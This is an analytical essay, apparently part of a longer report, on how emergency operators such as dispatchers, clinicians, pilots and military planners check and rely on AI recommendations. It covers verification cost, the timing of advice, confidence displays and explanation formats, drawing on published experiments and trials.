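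In the Swedish trial, Spangler and colleagues found no significant change over nearly four years in how often dispatchers followed the advice. But their best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by 2% a month. Over 46 months that would be a large drop, for example from 87% to 73%. The results are compatible with both a drop of this size and no change, so the trial does not show that reliance held steady.

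False alarms have also reduced clinicians' trust in hospital alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many during the first wave of COVID-19. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department whose clinicians had disengaged from an earlier alert that produced too many false positives. To avoid alert fatigue, the developers of the department's new model chose a threshold that would catch 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

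Operators may be slow to rely on a better tool after using a poor one. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026 had all used Epic's first model, and they kept the same workflow when they switched to the second. Suppose that 10% of the old alerts were true and 20% of the new ones are. A nurse who has learned to dismiss most alerts, and checks only ten of the new ones, has a 38% chance of finding at most one true alert. She would have expected one true alert in ten from the old model, so she would have no reason to check more.

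## How long it takes to check an AI recommendation

The *verification cost* of a piece of advice is the time and attention an operator needs to find out whether it is right. The time was treated as a given in the formula for when a check is worthwhile, but it can range from a glance to longer than the operator would have needed to solve the problem alone. The time and attention needed depend mainly on the kind of advice and the evidence that comes with it.

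### What a check consists of

Suppose a tool recommends that a dispatcher send ambulance 14 to a road crash because it can get there first, in six minutes. To check this, she has to find the ambulance's position and the state of the roads, which takes a few seconds if both are on her map and perhaps a minute if she has to radio the crew. Comparing this evidence with the recommendation is then quick.

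She also has to consider what the advice left out. The ambulance may lack equipment the casualty needs, or a closer one may be about to leave a hospital. No screen lists such omissions, so she has to rely on experience to know where to look and when to stop.

A plan can fail because of an omission even if every fact it states is correct. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in US Air Force trials of AI planning tools, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A tool might pair a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor, but fail to account for cloud that would stop the sensor from working. The weapon would suit the target, so an officer would have to consider the weather to catch the mistake.

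### When checking is as slow as solving

Let *s* be the time an operator needs to solve a problem alone, *c* the time needed to check the tool's answer, and *p* the chance that the answer is right. An operator who checks every answer, and solves the problem from scratch when the answer is wrong, takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*s* on average. This is quicker than working alone only if

*c* < *ps*.

If planning a route by hand takes ten minutes and the tool is right 90% of the time, any check shorter than nine minutes saves time on average, assuming the check never gives the wrong result. But if checking takes as long as planning by hand, the operator can save time only by following the advice unchecked.

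Some claims in a recommendation can take much longer to check than others. Suppose a rescue helicopter has to visit five sites, and a tool proposes an order. The pilot might need 20 seconds to add up the fuel for the six legs and see whether the helicopter has enough. To prove that no other order is faster, the pilot would have to compare the proposed order with 119 others, which would take about 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. With eight sites there are 40,320 possible orders, and the comparison would take over nine days. A pilot could dismiss many of them at a glance, but that would be a judgment and wouldn't prove that the proposed order is the fastest.

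| Advice | Quick check | What the quick check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This route is within range" | Add up the fuel for each leg | Whether the fuel and wind data are right |
| "This route is the fastest" | Confirm that the route is possible | Whether a better one exists |
| "The patient is allergic to penicillin", with the line from the record | Read the line | Whether the record is correct |
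| "There are no other aircraft in the area" | None | Everything, until someone searches the area |
| "The patient has a 30% chance of bleeding internally" | None | Whether this patient is bleeding, until a test or the outcome shows it |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares advice that is quick to check with NP-complete problems in mathematics. These may take an extremely long time to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One example is colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link.

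Fok and Weld use mazes to show that how easily a person can check an AI's answer depends on the question. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. Advice that something is absent, such as a threat or a second injury, is similarly hard to check, because the tool has nothing to show.

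In another version, the maze has three exits and the AI recommends one as the closest. Drawing the route to that exit helps little, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each of the three exits would let people outperform both the AI and themselves working unaided, but they did not test this. People would also have to trust that each route drawn was the shortest one to its exit.

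### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached it, for example by listing the features that counted most. An AI can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, and the explanation then makes the error more convincing. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots this may reject the correct answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem, so the explanation saves no time.

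Highlighting the text that supports an AI's answer makes some answers quick to check, but not all. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, a person can confirm the answer by reading the highlight. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reviewer may still say elsewhere that the film was terrible. The person has to read the rest of the review to check, which means doing the whole task themselves.

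To support the argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not outperform both. The remaining three were ambiguous because people did equally well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

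The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, and they could easily have put a borderline case on the side that suited the theory. Four of the five successes involved answering questions from text and the other involved a maze, so none resembles the work in a trauma bay. Fok and Weld also say that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify.

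They add two qualifications that matter in emergencies. First, a partial aid may be enough. For example, a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze could still make checking worthwhile. Second, the person needs to know what a valid answer looks like. A junior officer who does not know a jammer's range cannot check a plan that depends on it, however clearly the software sets out the steps.

### Showing people the evidence

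If verification helps, a tool could show its evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 crowd workers, who each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. The screen showed the verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents that participants could click to open. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

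About 64% of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Warren and colleagues think one reason for the difference was that the documents were on the same screen. If they are right, whether people check at all depends on how much effort it takes to find the evidence.

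Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so 33% of those they used were wrong, even though participants had several minutes and all the evidence the AI had. That is still much better than the 50% they would have got by accepting every verdict.

People partly used the explanations in place of the evidence. Of those without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, whether its verdicts were right or wrong. The explanations may therefore have spared people some reading with little downside, although the experiment did not test speed. It also did not measure how much the evidence itself helped, because everyone could open it.

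One limit of this approach is that checking the AI can take as long as answering the question without it, as happened in an early version of the task. Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The documents were enough to answer that question, so people often read them and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit.

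The whole session took 30 minutes on average, or less than four minutes per claim, including the time spent on instructions and questionnaires. That would be far too slow for an air-defence crew with 90 seconds to decide. Participants could also choose to do more research, whereas a crew that delays its decision has in effect decided to hold fire.

### Why accurate advice can increase mental effort

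Even a tool that is never wrong can give an operator more to think about. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) shows this with a model of *rational inattention*, in which people decide how much to investigate by weighing the benefit of a better answer against the effort of getting it.

In the basic version, a person has to answer yes or no and earns one point for being right. Investigating costs λ points for each unit by which it reduces the person's uncertainty. A higher λ means that thinking is more expensive, as it is under time pressure or when someone is doing several things at once. With *k* = *e*^(1/λ), the person investigates only if their initial probability of "yes" lies between

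1/(*k* + 1) and *k*/(*k* + 1).

Outside this range, they are sure enough to answer without looking. Inside it, they investigate until they are right with probability *k*/(*k* + 1).

The part of the evidence that the machine supplies is always correct and takes no effort to absorb. If that part is negative, the answer is certainly no. If it is positive, "yes" becomes more likely, but the rest of the evidence could still point to "no".

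In a hypothetical example, a control-room operator receives 1,000 warnings, of which 200 indicate a real fault. She is very busy (λ = 1), so she investigates only when the chance of a fault is between 27% and 73%. Each warning has a 20% chance of being real, so she dismisses them all. She spends no effort on checking and is right 800 times, but she misses all 200 faults.

Now a tool rules out 600 of the warnings with certainty. Half of the remaining 400 are real, and at 50% it is worth her while to investigate. She gets about 73% of these right, which brings her total to 892. Her accuracy has improved, but she is working harder than before, and she now raises 54 false alarms where she used to raise none. (She also misses 54 faults.)

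If she has more time, the tool reduces her effort instead. With λ = 0.3, she would investigate all 1,000 warnings without the tool and judge about 966 correctly. With it, she investigates only 400 and judges about 986 correctly, with 38% less effort. *Human and Machine* reports more generally that the machine can increase effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

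A tool bought to relieve an overloaded crew could therefore make the crew work harder. This is not necessarily a failure. The operator in the example could have kept dismissing everything, but she investigates because the gain in accuracy is worth more to her than the effort.

The conclusion that accuracy always improves depends heavily on the assumptions that the machine's evidence is incomplete but never false, that the operator knows exactly how informative it is, and that she divides her attention perfectly. At least the first two did not hold for the nursing students who did worse with misleading predictions. Boyacı and colleagues also assume that taking in the machine's output takes no effort. That is reasonable for a coloured light but not for a six-step plan, so the model probably understates the effort that a plan requires.

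### The US Air Force's DASH trials

AI tools can now propose plans much faster than anyone can read them. The US Air Force tested several in 2025 in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In DASH 2, six companies and an Air Force team built software to choose weapons for already identified targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, reports that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

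A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to review one tool's output for that hour. To keep up, the Air Force would need 17 such reviewers working without a break, or one who spent 0.6 seconds on each solution. A reviewer would probably need longer than ten seconds to do more than glance at whether the weapon suits the target.

However, a commander may need only one solution that works, so nobody has to review all of the roughly 300 the tool gave for each problem. Henley mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid. At that rate, a reviewer who checked solutions in random order and stopped at the first valid one would need about 29 checks for 20 problems, or less than five minutes at ten seconds each. Fire commanders choose in much the same way when they take the first option that will do.

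The five-minute figure holds only if the reviewer never makes a mistake. If each check catches only 60% of the invalid solutions, about 15% of the accepted ones will be invalid. Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to over 90%. At 90%, about 4% of the solutions accepted by the same reviewer would be invalid. Improving the tool would therefore improve the result more than asking the reviewer to hurry through more options.

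Taking the first workable solution also gives up much of the benefit of having 300. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, valued having so many because it would let commanders carry out several attacks at once. Choosing the best combination requires comparing the solutions, which takes far longer than confirming that one works.

Henley describes the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as "on par with human performance", but Major General Claude told The War Zone that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would still have to check them. He said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That is about three times as many options, whereas Henley claims 30 times as many, so they may have been counting different things.

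The task in DASH 3, later in 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools generated these in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. On these figures, an officer could spend 15 minutes checking a plan from the best tool and still finish sooner than someone planning from scratch. Henley doesn't report in either account how long officers spent checking.

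The comparison was not an even one. It set the best of several tools against the people as a whole, and the Air Force, which was sponsoring the tools, decided which plans were viable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave further reasons for caution:

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
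- Participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data and networks they knew. They had about 20 pages of new material to read beforehand, and often forgot or misremembered it.
- The company behind the best tool had reworked all of that material so that its software could read it.
- None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to arrive at a plan that forces can carry out.

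The trial was also a weak test of the kind of error Major General Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A plan could presumably count as viable even if nobody had checked whether cloud would block a sensor's view. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan can overlook the weather without containing a false statement.

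Officers who knew the situation produced workable plans only 48% of the time, so they might also fail to notice when a tool's plan was unworkable. As the maze shows, spotting a flaw can be easier than avoiding one, but only for someone who remembers the limit that the plan breaks. Officers who had forgotten a missile's range would miss the error whether the plan was their own or the tool's.

Officers may also use a plan as a draft. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. She was describing how complete the plans were, not how often they were right. An officer can complete a draft quickly when the gap is obvious, but if the plan leaves out something like the weather, the officer first has to notice the omission.

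### Reported review times for military targets

Reports on using AI to decide whether someone is a target have been much more disturbing than reports on using it to choose a weapon for a known target. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that at one stage he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, officers often checked little more than whether the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

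The Israel Defense Forces denied this account. They said they did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. They also said their information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions.

The two sides disagree about what the check involved as well as how long it took. Confirming that someone is a man can reveal an error only when the system has marked a woman. It cannot show whether a man is a militant, however long the analyst spends on it. To test that, an analyst would have to examine the underlying intelligence and consider what else might explain it, which could take as long as investigating the person without the system.

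### Reducing the amount of checking

A tool can reduce checking time by offering fewer options. If it gave three solutions to each of 20 problems instead of 300, reading all of them at ten seconds each would take ten minutes. But all three solutions to a problem could be invalid. If 70% of solutions are valid and errors are independent, this will happen for about one problem in 37, with a 42% chance of it happening at least once in 20 problems. If 90% are valid, the 42% falls to 2%. Errors from one tool are unlikely to be independent, though. If it ignores cloud cover, all three solutions may depend on the same blinded sensor, so three different kinds of plan are more useful than the three with the highest scores.

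Software can also reject impossible plans before anyone sees them. A program can take a fraction of a second to test fuel, range and whether a weapon works in the forecast weather. If 70% of plans are valid, and a filter removes 80% of the invalid ones while keeping every valid one, 92% of the plans that reach the officer will be valid. Major General Claude said that the two weeks of DASH 2 had not left enough time to build in "the checks and balances", and a simple rule could catch the error in his infrared example.

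The filter can test only for problems that its designers thought of and its data cover. If the planning tool and the filter both lack a cloud forecast, the bad plan will pass, and an officer who sees that it passed may be less likely to question it. The filter should therefore have its own source of data where possible, and the screen should show which conditions the filter tested so that the officer can spend the available time checking the others.

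When there is still too much to review, an organisation can direct checks to where errors are most likely or most harmful. Fok and Weld describe someone who knows that an AI rarely gives a false positive, and so accepts its positive answers and scrutinises only the negative ones. An organisation can also prioritise checks by risk group. Suppose a tool makes 360 recommendations an hour and the operator has time to check 60. The tool gets 20% wrong among 36 recommendations of a riskier type and 2% wrong among the other 324, which makes about 14 errors in total. A random 60 would include about two of these errors. Checking all 36 riskier recommendations and 24 of the others would cover nearly eight.

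The 24 routine checks would find only about one error every two hours, but they protect against a mistake in the sorting. If 20% of the supposedly routine recommendations were wrong, those checks would cover nearly five errors in the first hour. This sampling still lets about six errors an hour through unexamined. That may be acceptable for recommendations about which ambulance to move to a quieter station, since someone can move it back, but not for a decision to fire, where each recommendation needs its own check.

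## Timing and presenting advice so that it can be used in seconds

Even advice that is quick to check is no use if it appears after the operator has decided. This happened often in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, an experiment in which Angela Mastrianni and colleagues tested two displays on 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems. All had trained in treating major injuries, and nearly half were surgical residents.

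### Two displays for trauma teams

Each clinician judged 12 patients from videos based on difficult cases at a children's hospital. A voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the findings of the examination, while a monitor showed the vital signs. The clinician had to say whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. Time ran out 30 seconds after the voice stopped, or about two minutes after the video began.

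For three of the patients, clinicians had no further help. For another three, a display gathered the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones, but made no recommendations. For the other six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that 9 of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were right. They told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

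The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the synthesis and recommendation as with no support (plausible range 1.21 to 2.70). With the synthesis alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The second range includes a substantial benefit, so synthesis alone may still help. The difference between the two displays was not significant either (p = 0.15). Neither display made clinicians slower.

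### What produced the gain

Clinicians often did not see the recommendations, so following them may not fully explain the result. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. The same happened in 31 of the 102 decisions with an incorrect one.

Those who did see a correct recommendation seldom changed their answers. Mastrianni and colleagues report that 15 answers changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. The second figure may be a mistake, because their breakdown of the 69 wrong answers adds up to only 66 and omits people who first answered after the recommendation appeared. If those people gave the 15 wrong answers, only three answers changed from right to wrong, and the net gain from changed answers was 12 correct decisions. If the reported figure is right, the net gain was zero.

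The timing of the answers also counts against the obvious explanation. This table shows the share of final answers that were correct, grouped by when clinicians settled on them.

| Support | While the voice was speaking | After it finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two displays were identical while the voice was speaking, yet clinicians who were going to receive a recommendation did better. Part of that difference arises because the first column leaves out people who later corrected a wrong answer. With those people included, the published counts imply that clinicians were right about 62% of the time before they could see a recommendation and about 64% of the time in the end, compared with about 56% without support. Most of the advantage was therefore present before the recommendations appeared.

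Clinicians who expected a recommendation may have listened more carefully, but the experiment did not test this. Chance could also explain much of the early advantage. The odds ratios account for some patients being harder to judge than others, but the percentages in the table do not.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations often worked by making clinicians reconsider. Eighteen participants said they had taken the recommendations into account, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because "it forces me to stop and think". But if reconsidering had produced most of the gain, more wrong answers should have changed to right ones. Decisions were also not significantly better when the recommendation was correct than when it was incorrect (p = 0.47). The experiment gives some reason to use the full display, but only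 weak evidence that the recommendation was the part that helped.

### When the advice should arrive

Clinicians gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the hospital's vital signs, but before hearing the physical examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their first answers. A recommendation given only after all the findings are in will often reach people who have already decided.

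A tool that advises earlier has less information and will be wrong more often. Suppose that clinicians are right 60% of the time alone, and that those who have not yet decided will follow the tool. An early recommendation that is right 70% of the time and reaches 80% of them raises overall accuracy to 68%. A late one that is right 85% of the time but reaches only 25% raises it to about 66%. The earlier advice is slightly better on average, even though clinicians follow wrong advice for 24 patients in 100 instead of about four. A hospital might still prefer the late advice if it thinks the tool's mistakes would be worse than the clinicians' own. (These figures are invented.)

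A tool could also help clinicians decide whether to wait for more information. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing how likely a missing piece of information is to change the recommendation, how long it would take to get, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. A surgeon deciding whether to operate before a brain scan, for example, needs all three. For sepsis, Zhang and colleagues propose software that suggests which laboratory tests would most reduce the uncertainty about a patient.

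Advice can also go unused in a real trauma room. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* followed 30 resuscitations in which a physician used a program called TraumaFlow. The teams neither carried out nor discussed 47% of its 74 recommendations, or about 35. Only about 12 of the 74 were judged inappropriate, so at least 23 of the unused recommendations were not. The most frequent omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, which teams did not give in ten cases where it may have been needed. These figures do not show whether the advice came too late, or whether staff missed it or silently rejected it.

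### Asking for a first answer

If early advice might sway operators too much, a designer can make them think first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such methods, called cognitive forcing, including asking people for their own answer before showing the recommendation and delaying the recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods as effective at getting people to think about advice but unpopular with users. The tool also gives people no help while they work out their first answer.

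Mastrianni and colleagues report, citing earlier research, that cognitive forcing can also make people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Suppose a tool and an operator disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the tool is right in 70 of them. If having to answer first makes the operator accept 60% of both the right and the wrong advice instead of 80%, the operator avoids six of the tool's errors but loses 14 of its corrections. Asking for an answer first would help only if the operator were right more often than the tool in these disagreements, or if the pause helped the operator tell good advice from bad.

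Answering before seeing the advice also takes longer. Under the countdown in the alien-medicine puzzles, players who did this took about a third longer than those who saw the advice first, and scored almost the same. Experienced clinicians may lose less time, since many will have formed a first answer anyway. But they may object to extra steps, as ophthalmologists did when a tool prompted them to justify some of their decisions.

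A captain in Zhang and colleagues' study said that if he announces which airport he prefers, the first officer is likely to agree, so he waits to hear the first officer's view before giving his own. He and several other pilots thought software could likewise show its recommendation only after they had made up their minds.

A trauma display could hold back its recommendation until the clinician enters an answer or a set time has passed. The time limit matters because a clinician who is struggling to decide may need the advice most. Mastrianni and colleagues accept that if indecision is delaying treatment, the tool may have to give its recommendation before the clinician answers.

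### Support that begins before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to help pilots think for themselves while still giving them support. In their account, pilots reason forward when they start with the weather, fuel and runways and work towards a choice of airport, and backward when they start with the recommended airport and look for something wrong with it. Pilots who reason backward can easily overlook a problem that the software has not considered.

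Thirty-two professional pilots used a flight simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports. The researchers gave eight pilots each version of the software:

- The *baseline* listed the facts about each airport, but only once an emergency had begun.
- The *recommendation* version also ranked the airports and recommended up to three of them.
- The *continuous* version showed the list during normal flight too, with possible problems in yellow or red, but never recommended an airport.
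- The *combined* version gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which looked sensible, but many other aircraft were heading there and it was filling up. The table did not include traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted a pilot as over-relying on the AI if he or she chose Hanover without considering traffic.

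| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after engine failure, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation version produced significantly more over-reliance than the baseline (p = 0.02). With so few pilots, the difference between six and three could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. Pilots' comments as they worked give some further support to the idea that it is safer. In the recommendation group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic were among the three who had put the recommendations aside and found their own options.

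The last column of the table comes from a different scenario, in which an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The time saving with the recommendation version was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.066), but the savings with the other two versions were. In a third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many of them had already picked Casablanca in case they had to land quickly, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Nearly everyone chose Casablanca whichever version they had.

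Timing started when the pilot opened the software or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out some of the work, which pilots had done during normal flight when they had plenty of time. Preparing in advance therefore suits operators who have a quiet period first, such as aircrews and control-room staff. A trauma team may also have a few minutes to prepare between the ambulance's call and the patient's arrival, but a dispatcher cannot prepare for a particular caller.

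Preparation helps less when people have prepared for a different emergency. When Hamburg closed, pilots had mostly been planning for an urgent landing, but now they needed an airport that suited the passengers and the company. They were under no time pressure, and none of the versions made them significantly faster.

### A synthesis can mislead too

A display without a recommendation still influences decisions through what it includes and emphasises. Zhang and colleagues' software marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table thought the wet runway was no problem, and seven of the eight chose Berlin. Many pilots who saw the red marking also judged the runway safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and only four of the eight with continuous support chose Berlin. In the Ohio State nursing experiment, annotations could also mislead participants without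 a prediction.

Operators may be less wary of a synthesis because it seems factual. Participants in the trauma experiment worried about relying too much on the recommendations, but few had concerns about the synthesis, and one called it "pretty objective". The display showed whether the available findings were normal but did not point out which ones the team still lacked. Mastrianni and colleagues think showing these gaps could have prompted clinicians to consider waiting.

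A synthesis can also be too long. Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the software's main benefit was bringing so much information together quickly, which even the baseline did, but six found the amount overwhelming. Some suggested leaving out normal values, since good visibility at ten airports does not help a pilot choose between them. If the software hides normal values, it should clearly mark missing data, or a pilot may assume that a missing value is normal.

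Another approach is to show people where to look. Zhang and colleagues describe a program by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing how likely that is. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, even if that meant more false leads. If the program does miss very few, pathologists who find nothing in any of the suggested areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear, which makes a negative result easier to check.

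### Confidence levels

A confidence level can help an operator decide how much checking a recommendation needs. With the earlier figures for harm from errors and delay, a check that is worth 24 seconds when the tool is 90% likely to be right is worth 72 seconds at 70%. These times are only useful if the tool is well calibrated, meaning it is right in about 70% of the cases it rates at 70%. Zhang and colleagues note that confidence displays have repeatedly helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but that models can be wrong with high confidence.

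In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared confidence levels with other aids in an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six additions to it. When they saw only the AI's answer, they were about as willing to accept bad advice as good. They gave up 46% of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 42% of their own mistakes when it was right.

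Accuracy rose significantly among people who saw confidence levels (p = 0.004), but not among those whom the AI asked questions meant to prompt reflection (p = 0.302). Chen and colleagues suggest that answering the questions took too much mental effort. That would be a greater problem in an emergency, whereas an operator can read a confidence level at a glance. However, each aid had only 18 users, and a third attempt at the same question may have raised accuracy by itself.

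Staff also have to act on the confidence level they are shown. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers saw whether the tool's confidence was high or low, but followed its advice about equally often in both cases. An organisation could make the display more useful by agreeing what staff should do at each level, for example acting at once when confidence is high and looking at two named readings when it is low.

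### A simpler signal

Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed emergency physicians, some of whom found risk levels hard to use. One physician said a "medium risk" label would leave them asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" In a separate survey of 19 physicians, 17 wanted a recommendation, 15 wanted a probability, and only three wanted details of the model's performance.

Replacing a precise score with a few categories discards information, but it can improve decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with about 150 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists decided which real past loan applications to approve. Each judged ten applications under each of five conditions: no AI, an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and three in which a message showed only whether that estimate was above a single threshold (30%, 50%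 or 70%).

| Signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% message improved accuracy by four percentage points over the full estimate, and specialists took about three seconds (7%) less per application. The other two messages did no better than the full estimate, so the benefit depended on which threshold the researchers chose.

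An invented example shows how less information can help. A specialist thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, and the AI estimates 55%. The specialist gives the two equal weight, arrives at 45% and refuses the loan. But the AI's estimate uses everything on the form and more, so the specialist should have followed it. Now suppose the specialist sees only that the estimate is above 50%, and knows that such estimates average 80%. Equal weighting gives 57.5%, and the specialist approves the loan. The specialist still gives too much weight to their own view, but the simpler signal has changed the decision.

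Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under certain conditions, the best dividing line is close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. Standard decision theory puts that point at

harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss).

The loan specialists earned the same bonus for each kind of correct decision, so the line was 50%. If failing to give a needed transfusion did nine times as much harm as giving an unnecessary one, the line would be a 10% chance that the patient needed a transfusion. A display that divided patients at 50% would then give the wrong signal for everyone between 10% and 50%.

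The loan specialists worked without the pressure of an emergency. They had no time limit, took over 40 seconds per case, and made no decisions that affected real applicants. They also had no information that the AI lacked, which is why the AI alone, at 82%, beat them under every condition. A trauma physician can see the patient and may notice something that the software has no data on. To weigh that against the advice, the physician needs to know whether the AI's estimate was 51% or 99%, which a simple "yes" does not show. A display could show the recommended action in large type with the estimate beside it, but this might bring back the problem that the simpler signal was meant to solve. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test that combination.

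### Explanations in sentences

Language models can now give a fluent reason for any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons help. The study asked 320 people online to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, that were right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

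None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. The neutral ones significantly increased how often people followed the AI, and further analysis indicated that much of the increase under the three styles came from cases where the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. More persuasive language did not increase reliance further. People given extremely persuasive explanations followed the AI less often than those given neutral ones, and took much longer to respond.

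The recorded times also leave out most of the delay an explanation adds, because the text appeared word by word and the clock started only when it was complete. An operator in an emergency would have to spend that time reading, or ignore the text.

Time pressure may also change the effect of an explanation. Haduong and Smith used time limits and money to put people under pressure as they judged hotel reviews with different kinds of AI explanation. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved how people used the advice, and others made it worse. A display that works well in an unhurried test may do harm in an emergency, so designers need to test each explanation under the pressure its users will face.

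Of the 32 pilots, 17 asked what the software's figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach and whether the remaining fuel included the reserve that they must not use. Only three wondered why the software had recommended a particular airport. A label such as "fuel after reserve" would answer the question about fuel. Unlike a description of how the software weighs its criteria, the label would also help a pilot check the recommendation.

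### When the tool is outside its competence

Software can easily detect some of its limits. A trauma tool can recognise that a blood-pressure reading is missing or ten minutes old, or that a patient is younger than anyone in its training data. The display can then state the problem and withdraw the recommendation, while leaving the known facts on the screen. A clinician who sees "No recommendation: blood pressure missing" knows to take a reading, which would not be clear from "Low confidence".

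A display can also list important factors that the tool never considers. The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study had heard a general warning about such factors, but six of the eight in the recommendation group still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. A reminder beside the recommendation, such as "traffic not included", might work better because it names something the pilot can ask air traffic control about. One pilot suggested an empty column where crews could enter their own factors. But designers can only list factors they have thought of, and a long list would take time to read.

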